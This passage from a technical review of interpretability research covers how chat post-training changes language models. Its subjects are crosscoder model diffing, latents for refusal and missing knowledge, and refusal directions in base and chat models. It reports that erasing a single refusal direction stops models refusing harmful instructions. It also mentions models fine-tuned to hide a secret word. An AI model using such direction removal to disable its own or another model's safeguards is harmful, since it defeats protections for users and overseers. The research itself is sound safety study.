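$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, and its norm is computed separately for each row. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, Du and colleagues picked the ten with the lowest variance. In every comparison, at least eight of the ten were the same before and after post-training, and the shared neurons' ratio of weight size to log variance barely changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

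The result makes it unlikely that post-training changed what these neurons write to the residual stream. But Du and colleagues compared the neurons' output weights, not their activity. If earlier layers activate these neurons less strongly in the chat model, its confidence will rise even though the output weights are unchanged. The comparison could not detect this kind of reweighting.

They also did not examine token-frequency neurons, which *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes as another way of regulating confidence. These neurons move the output towards or away from tokens' overall frequencies in text, which are roughly what a model should predict when it knows nothing more specific. To test both kinds of neuron, researchers could run a base model and its chat version on the same text, copy the neurons' activations from the base model into the chat model,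 and measure how much of the overconfidence disappears. If most of it remained, the cause would more likely be in the layers just before the last one, where the leading token's advantage had already begun to grow in Mistral.

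## Which features appear only after chat training?

The comparisons of truth, error and confidence started from signals that researchers had chosen in advance, so they could not reveal features nobody had thought to look for. A crosscoder can, because it learns one dictionary of latents for a base model and its chat model together and shows how strongly each model uses each latent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and found latents for refusals, false statements and missing knowledge that are strong in the chat model and weak or absent in the base model. The paper also showed that the original training method makes many of the base model's features look new in the chat model. Even a latent that still appears specific to the chat model after the paper's corrections may be a new combination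 of features that the base model already had.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders in what they described as a preliminary note. Researchers run the same text through both models and read the residual stream at the same layer and token. This gives two vectors, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The crosscoder's encoder combines them into a single activation for each latent $j$:

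$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and training keeps most activations at zero on any given token. Two decoders then use the same activations to reconstruct the two vectors:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

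Each latent therefore has one activation but a separate direction for each model. If both models represent a concept, both directions need to be long enough to reconstruct it. If only the chat model represents it, the base model's direction can shrink towards zero without making the reconstruction worse.

The relative norm difference turns the lengths of the two directions into a score between 0 and 1:

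$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent whose direction has a length of 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the chat model scores $\tfrac12(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975$. If the two lengths were equal, it would score 0.5. Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can still have a nonzero direction in the base model. At a score of 0.9, that direction is a fifth as long as the one in the chat model.

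Crosscoders with 73,728 latents, trained on a mixture of web text and chat logs, read both models at layer 13 of 26. With the original loss, the crosscoder had 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 3,176 chat-only latents. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that most of the chat-only latents seemed like noise, so their number probably overstates how many features chat training created.

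### Why old features can look new

The original loss adds up the reconstruction errors $\varepsilon$ for both models and an L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and the lengths of their directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

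Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can produce a false chat-only latent. One, which they call complete shrinkage, can occur when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Removing the base direction altogether may then reduce the penalty more than it increases the error.

For a simplified example, take a latent with an activation of 1 whose concept has a true length of 5 in the chat model and 2 in the base model. Let $c$ and $b$ be the lengths that the crosscoder learns, and let the loss be

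$$(5-c)^2 + (2-b)^2 + 4(c+b)$$

The loss is smallest at $c = 3$ and $b = 0$, because dropping the base direction adds only 4 to the error, while keeping it at its true length would add 8 to the penalty. The latent then scores 1.0 and looks chat-only, although the true lengths would give a score of 0.8.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because

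$$f\left(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right) = f\,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\,\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$$

This matters most when both models represent a concept with the same direction but do not always use it on the same text. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents, one for text where both models use the concept, one for text where only the base model does, and one for text where only the chat model does. But L1 training can reach the same loss with only two latents, one for all of the base model's uses of the concept and one for all of the chat model's.

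In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. The pairs that overlap are artefacts, but the others suggest that post-training may change when a feature is active while leaving its direction almost unchanged.

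### Checking whether the base model has the concept

To detect the artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations after all. For each latent, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

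They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. A ratio near 1 means the latent is equally present in both models, and a ratio near 0 means it is specific to the chat model.

Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens and the chat model represents its concept on all of them. If the base model represents the concept as strongly as the chat model does, but on only 30 of those tokens, the ratio is 0.3. The ratio is also 0.3 if the base model represents the concept on all 100 tokens but 30% as strongly. What the base model does on other tokens does not affect the ratio, because the latent's activation there is zero.

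To find out which artefact affects a latent, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, uses the part that the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A high value indicates complete shrinkage, where the base model contains the concept but the latent's direction for that model has shrunk to zero. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value indicates decoupling, where other latents already represent the concept for the base model. They count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

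### How many chat-only latents remain

BatchTopK training replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k = 100$ for Gemma. Because training no longer penalizes a direction's length, it doesn't push useful base directions to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents also becomes wasteful, since the pair uses two of the $nk$ activations on a token where one shared latent would use one.

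The number of chat-only latents in Gemma fell from 3,176 to 134. The table shows the same comparison for other models, including two that were trained further after post-training. A latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
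| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-based reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The 134 latents are an incomplete count of what chat training added to layer 13. When Minder and colleagues selected latents by scaling ratio instead of direction length, 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder fell below a strict cut-off of 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. At a cut-off of 0.4, the numbers were 979 and 201. The count therefore depends heavily on how much of a concept the base model may have before the concept no longer counts as new.

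Far more latents were shared. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 62,373 of the 73,728 latents had directions of similar length in both models, and 61% of these had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. The chat model's directions tended to be somewhat longer. We would expect this pattern if post-training mostly reweighted existing features, with some rotation.

### What a crosscoder can miss

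BatchTopK training has its own bias, towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which training favours a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 only in the chat model. They tried giving each model its own limit, but this produced more decoupled latents and no gain in truly chat-specific ones.

The bias also affects which chat-only latents a crosscoder finds. According to Dumas and colleagues, such a latent has to be disproportionately important to be included in the dictionary, so it tends to be active on many tokens. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic research update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated concepts. A short label for a chat-only latent may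 therefore leave out part of what the latent does.

Small changes are especially easy to miss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as hiding a secret word or believing a false fact. Such training can change behaviour considerably while barely changing the activations, so it contributes little to the reconstruction loss. Their version therefore also requires the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

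$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here $W^{\text{tuned}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues report that the method found latents responsible for the trained behaviour in all ten of their test models, whereas existing crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects. The zeros for medical training and further RL are therefore weak evidence that those stages added nothing.

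In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address the same bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The reserved latents recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives, some of which were actually shared concepts. Because the architecture sets the other model's direction to zero, that zero is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

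With this method, they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B and found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The two models differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so the result does not show which stage produced the feature.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

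$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The gap to close is the divergence when $S$ is empty. They used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model.

Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's shrank the gap between the two models by 59% over full replies and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens. They matter for refusals because the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model answers.

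They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in each crosscoder and split them in half by that score. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. But when they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents, but relative norm difference did not identify them.

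New features explain only part of the 50%, because the better half contained 1,588 latents and only 134 met the definition of chat-only. When Dumas and colleagues restricted the test to latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder closed only about 10% to 20% of the gap. The rest must come from latents that the base model also uses substantially and from differences that the dictionary does not capture.

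The crosscoder misses a large part of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full replies, its reconstruction error closed about as much of the gap as its reconstruction did. Dumas and colleagues got better coverage by training an SAE directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and its error closed 30%. (The effects are not additive, so the two figures can total more than 100%.) However, a latent in this SAE may describe an old feature that has become stronger, so better coverage does not mean more new features.

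### Latents for refusal, false information and missing knowledge

Minder and colleagues describe a set of interpretable chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The table gives their scores for the latents most relevant to hallucination and refusal. Template tokens are the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

| Latent | What activates it | Relative norm difference | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Share of activations on template tokens |
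|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 0.936 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 27.0% |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 0.925 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 54.3% |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | 0.917 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 48.0% |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 0.918 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 32.3% |
| 38009 | A refusal that the model has just given | 0.902 | 0.025 | 0.061 | 96.6% |
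| 14350 | False information from the user | 0.930 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 16.0% |
| 62019 | False information, with more activity on template tokens | 0.953 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 47.5% |
| 58070 | A request that leaves out necessary information | 0.949 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 24.8% |
| 6583 | Knowledge boundaries | 0.945 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 38.7% |

The paper's summary labels latent 24613 as "stereotype" and latent 20384 as "harmful instructions", but latent 20384 responds to stereotypes in the paper's example prompts. The descriptions above follow the examples rather than the summary.

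All nine latents meet the definition of chat-specific. Their error ratios are close to zero, so they show no sign of complete shrinkage. Their reconstruction ratios are low but not zero. For the knowledge-boundaries latent, the base model's reconstruction contains the chat direction about a quarter as strongly as the chat model's does, and the base direction is about 11% as long as the chat direction. Minder and colleagues warn that a non-zero reconstruction ratio can arise because a new feature overlaps with unrelated old ones. It could also mean that the base model has a weak version of the feature, as the reweighting hypothesis predicts.

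The four harm-related latents have different triggers. The stereotype latent reached 53.5 on "Why are men so evil?" and stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb, while latent 7736 was active on all of the example prompts. To test whether such latents cause refusals, Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and added a latent's chat direction throughout the input. When they added latent 70149 at its highest observed activation, the model began by saying that it could not provide the instructions, and mentioned safety precautions. The stereotype latent had to be added at five times its observed maximum before the model warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese-making, so these latents can start a refusal but did not sustain one.

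Latent 6583 is the most relevant to hallucination. It was inactive on "Who are the Giants?", but its activation reached 46.4 on a question about how the Giants had played the day before. Its activation reached 52.4 on a question about the current price of gold, and it was inactive on a question about what determines that price. The topic is the same within each pair, so the latent seems to respond to whether the model can access the information.

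These examples all depend on time-sensitive information, such as yesterday's score, that pretraining cannot supply. A question about an obscure person is different because the fact exists but the model happens not to know it. The published examples do not include an unfamiliar name, so it is unclear whether latent 6583 has the same function as the can't-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also do not include a steering test of this latent, so its effect on knowledge refusals is unknown. The L1 crosscoder also contained a latent for knowledge boundaries, with an error ratio of 0.043 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.243. Because this latent appeared under a different training loss, the feature is less likely to be an artifact of one dictionary.

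### New features or new combinations of old ones?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish features that chat training created from existing features that became active in different situations. Latent scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent is active. If post-training made an old feature for missing information active when a user asks for the price of gold, the scaling ratio on that question would therefore be near zero, just as it would for a newly created feature. Dumas and colleagues note that a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for old features that the chat model reuses in new contexts.

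If post-training had only changed what triggers an old feature, the dictionary should often contain another latent with almost the same direction for the feature's original use. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6. This is some evidence that chat-only latents are not just old features with new triggers, but the original use might be too rare in the training text to have its own latent, or post-training might also have rotated the feature's direction.

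A combination of base-model features would also pass this check. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular base-model directions of length 1, the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, so it would look new.

The false-information latent is a plausible case. It reached an activation of 48.0 when a user stated that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and was inactive when the user placed it in Paris. Du and colleagues found that base models already separate true statements from false ones, so chat training would not have had to create a signal for falsehood. It might have combined that signal with another for "the user is telling the assistant something". If the latent is active only when both conditions hold, some component must compute the combination, and that computation could be new even if both signals are old. Researchers could check this by putting the same false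 sentence in a news article, where a latent that responds to the combination should stay inactive.

Template tokens further complicate the comparison, because a latent might look chat-only if the base model cannot process these tokens, even if it has the concept. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which have little meaning for a base model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that Gemma's official chat template often breaks the base model, and therefore uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models.

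In that replication's crosscoder, 265 of 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the template. They suggest that the format and the smaller dictionary may each explain part of the difference. This concern is greatest for latent 38009, which has 96.6% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 38.7% for the knowledge-boundaries latent. Repeating the experiment with plain labels would show whether the knowledge-boundaries latent still looks specific to the chat model.

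Applying a base model's SAE to the chat model gives only a rough idea of which features are new. If the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well, most of the base model's features have probably survived. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that whether an SAE transfers depends on the model and the fine-tuning. In a Gemma 2B model, some individual features seemed to transfer even though the SAE as a whole performed poorly. An SAE could also reconstruct activations well on average but lack a few refusal features, because those features are active on so few tokens.

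Dumas and colleagues also searched a base-model SAE for latents that had become much stronger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and found nothing they could interpret. We would expect this if the chat features were new, but the researchers list other possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and a dictionary that was too small.

A better test would allow one concept to be active at different times in the two models. Dumas and colleagues mention one such design, the tied crosscoder, in which the same latent can have a different activation in each model. If the refusal or knowledge-boundaries latent had a base-model counterpart active on interviews or customer-service transcripts, chat training would be better described as reusing an existing feature than as creating a new one. If no counterpart appeared even in a large dictionary trained on many such transcripts, the case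 that chat training created the feature would be stronger.

Steering the base model would provide separate evidence. Kassem and colleagues include this step because a direction found after fine-tuning may correspond to an ability the base model already had but did not normally express. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a related test that does not rely on the crosscoder's labels. They fit a linear map between two models' activations, translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, steer both, and have a language model rate how similar the responses are. If steering with the knowledge-boundaries direction made a base model continue a dialogue with "I don't have access to that information", the base model's later layers must already be able to turn that direction into a refusal.

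One small experiment suggests that a base model's later layers can use some of what chat training adds. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat model, a few at a time from the first layer up, and asked each hybrid who had trained it. Hybrids with only the earlier layers replaced answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replaced layers extended past layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues propose that the chat model's layers signal that the speaker is a chatbot, and the remaining base layers fill in the chatbot most common in their training text. If so, pretraining had already prepared those base layers to respond to a signal that the base model would not normally produce in that conversation.

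## Do base models already refuse harmful requests?

Some base models refuse about half of harmful requests, and a chat model's refusal direction also works in them. Harm refusal therefore offers more direct evidence of reweighting than knowledge refusal does. In Gemma 2 2B, though, the latents for harmful requests looked specific to the chat model, as if chat training had created them. The clearest results also come from only two model families, whose pretraining text may have included refusals written by ChatGPT.

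### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal of harmful requests in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction prevented a model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

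The causal evidence here is broader than it is for knowledge refusal, because both interventions worked in many models. But Arditi and colleagues drew this conclusion from finished chat models, so their evidence doesn't show whether the direction existed before post-training.

### Base models refuse too

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) credits Kissane and colleagues with showing in 2024 that base models already refuse many harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model made from each, presenting every instruction as a turn in a dialogue between a user and an assistant. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

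| Average over three models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% |

Scoring replies by matching set phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. Base models vary their wording more than chat models do, so the 48% refusal rate may be too low. The method can also wrongly count an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal of harm. Kissane and colleagues read the replies to check the scoring, and the low refusal rate on harmless requests shows that the base models were not just apologising whatever the request.

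Chat training seems to have strengthened the models' response to harm without making them more inclined to refuse in general. In the approximation that Wang and colleagues use, a lower threshold for refusing would raise the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount for every request. In the table, the log-odds for harmful requests rose by 2.28, from −0.08 to 2.20. The same increase would have taken refusals of harmless requests from 3% to about 23%, but they stayed at 3%. This calculation is rough because the rates are averages over three models.

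To find out whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism, Kissane and colleagues took a refusal direction from each. Adding either direction to the base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, removing either direction from the base model stopped most of its refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism these two models already had.

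This experiment steers a base model, which nobody seems to have done for knowledge refusal. The results meet most of the conditions for reweighting, because the base model has the direction, uses it to refuse, and responds to the chat model's version of it. Under reweighting, the base model's direction should also work in the chat model, but the evidence for that is mixed. Du and colleagues found that it partly worked in Qwen 1.5 0.5B but had little effect in Gemma 2 9B, so Gemma's chat model may also rely on something its base model lacks.

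### Did the base models learn refusals from ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users have since posted many of its replies online. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later, so their pretraining text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. If it does, the base models have in effect already had some supervised training in refusing. Kissane and colleagues' result would then show that the models learned to refuse during pretraining, but not that they could have learned it from ordinary human text alone.

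Refusals in base models could also come from sources other than ChatGPT transcripts. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and also mixed in examples of instructions. The composition of Qwen 1.5's data is unknown, but it may have been similar. The term "base model" is therefore less precise than it sounds, since a recent one may have been trained on a good deal of assistant dialogue before post-training officially begins.

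LLaMA 1 7B provides a partial check, because its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but it tended to do so in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna, the chat model made from it, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction from either model made base LLaMA 1 refuse more often. With the base model's own direction, many of the extra refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent" refusals, in which the model responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

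LLaMA 1 differed most clearly from Qwen and Gemma when Kissane and colleagues removed a refusal direction. Removing either the base model's direction or Vicuna's had little effect on base LLaMA 1's refusals. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. This suggests that chat training gave Vicuna a mechanism that LLaMA 1 did not have, or at least did not depend on. Kissane and colleagues note that the results could also be due to LLaMA 1 being a weaker model. It sometimes just repeated the instruction, so a single direction may control its behaviour less cleanly for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

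To address the contamination objection, they also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection released in 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as an AI that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, with no mention of harm, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, we can't tell whether Pythia was responding to the harm in the requests or would have refused almost anything.

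A base model could learn to refuse from ordinary text, since people often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how, and a human assistant who receives a criminal instruction might well decline. The results for LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that some refusals probably don't require ChatGPT's text in the training data. But the single, chat-like mechanism in Gemma and Qwen may still have come from that text. Pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot dialogue in its data and one without, would settle this.

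### Connecting known harms to a general refusal

Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, hypothesize that Claude 3.5 Haiku learns about different kinds of harm separately in pretraining, and that a shared route to refusal forms only when fine-tuning connects them.

Their attribution graph for a request to make a bomb shows how such a mechanism works in the finished model. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and features for human–assistant dialogue together activate general features for harmful requests and refusal, and the model begins to refuse.

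Lindsey and colleagues checked whether this structure held beyond one prompt by estimating how strongly features influence one another across prompts in general. The features that feed into the general harmful-request features often represent one type of danger, such as a backdoor in code, and are mostly active in text like that used for pretraining. The general harmful-request features are mostly active in conversations where a person asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate.

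An intervention supports the distinction between a dangerous topic and a harmful request. In one conversation, Haiku had written the word "bomb" without refusing. Strongly activating a feature for making a bomb led it to refuse at once, while activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

This shows how the parts fit together in the finished model, but the claim about when they formed is based on weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. Pretraining text may seldom activate these features, so finding few of them is compatible with a base model that refuses half of harmful requests when a prompt makes refusal relevant.

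Dictionaries for other models do contain refusal latents. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used SAEs trained on the activations of base models to study the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared seven kinds of harmful request and found seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama that mattered for refusing all of them. Other latents mattered only for certain kinds. Suppressing latents for harm reduced the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama when random latents were suppressed.

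The order is therefore the same as in Haiku, from particular harms to a shared refusal stage. The base-model dictionaries also make it less likely that post-training created the shared stage from nothing. Some of Llama's shared latents relate to compliance and approval, concepts a base model needs for ordinary text. Post-training may have repurposed these latents to control whether the assistant complies.

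Kissane and colleagues' steering results are harder to reconcile with the wiring hypothesis. They computed each direction from many kinds of harmful instruction, and removing it stopped most refusals in the base versions of Gemma and Qwen. Those models, at least, had a shared route from harm to refusal before chat training. Haiku's base model may have lacked one, or fine-tuning may have extended an existing route to more kinds of harm.

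### Is refusal the same as detecting harm?

A direction that controls refusal might represent either the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse it. Researchers usually compute the direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, and these groups differ in both respects.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used exceptions to tell them apart. They studied chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and read the residual stream at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The tokens between them only mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. At each position and layer, they scored an activation $h$ by whether it was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted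 harmless ones:

$$s(h) = \cos\left(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused, harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted, harmless}}\right)$$

They then applied the score to harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the score mostly depended on whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt it depended on whether the model refused. The harmfulness signal therefore appears to come first, with the refusal signal forming while the model processes the template tokens.

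The two directions were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make the models refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. To show that the directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

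Because harm detection and refusal are separate, they may have different origins. Post-training could have changed either one, or the connection between them. Harm detection probably predates post-training, since probes for unsafe requests already work well in base models. Zhao and colleagues also found it hard to alter, because further training that made their models comply with harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness score. If training can break the connection without changing detection, training that teaches refusal may also work mainly by changing the connection. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harmfulness signal through the stages of training, but they tested only chat models.

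Another of their findings fits the wiring hypothesis. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. We would expect this if many detectors fed into one response, whichever stage of training had connected them.

### How many refusal directions are there?

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of request that a model should decline or might decline by mistake. Some were harmful, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others left out necessary information, had no definite answer or asked for something beyond the model's abilities. For each category, they computed a direction from at least 32 requests of that type and as many harmless ones. Many of the directions were far from parallel:

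| Directions compared | Source of the requests | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | One dataset | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests and requests beyond the model's abilities | One dataset | 0.69 |
| Harmful requests and other harmful requests | Two datasets | 0.66 |
| Harmful requests and requests beyond the model's abilities | Two datasets | 0.30 |
| Harmless requests that seem harmful and incomplete requests | Two datasets | −0.06 |

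Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but their results also show how much a direction depends on the choice of dataset. The directions for two sets of harmful requests from different sources were slightly less similar (0.66) than those for harmful and unsupported requests from the same source (0.69). Differences in topic, length or phrasing must therefore explain some of the variation, so finding 11 directions does not imply that there are 11 separate mechanisms.

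Adding almost any of these directions to the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, as the strength increased. Refusals rose more gradually with the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests. The directions differed most in the wording they produced. Some led to remarks about law or safety, while others led to confusion or a statement that the task was impossible.

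Joad and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 latents and listed, for each of 11 categories, the 1,000 that best distinguished refused from accepted requests. In a middle layer, 517 latents appeared on all 11 lists. If the lists were unrelated, we would expect none. The different directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of a large set of shared latents and smaller groups that affect style or respond to particular topics.

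The core may still contain more than one route to refusal. Removing a direction for harmful requests stopped nearly all refusals in Gemma but far fewer in Llama, which suggests that Llama has backup routes. Joad and colleagues also cite Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that a cone of directions can control refusal. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen influential refusal features in Haiku that fell into loose groups.

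The number of directions doesn't by itself indicate whether post-training reweighted existing directions or created new ones. Pretraining could have produced the core and post-training added the variations in style, or post-training could have produced both. Since Joad and colleagues did not test base models, we don't know how many of the 517 shared latents would also predict a base model's refusals.

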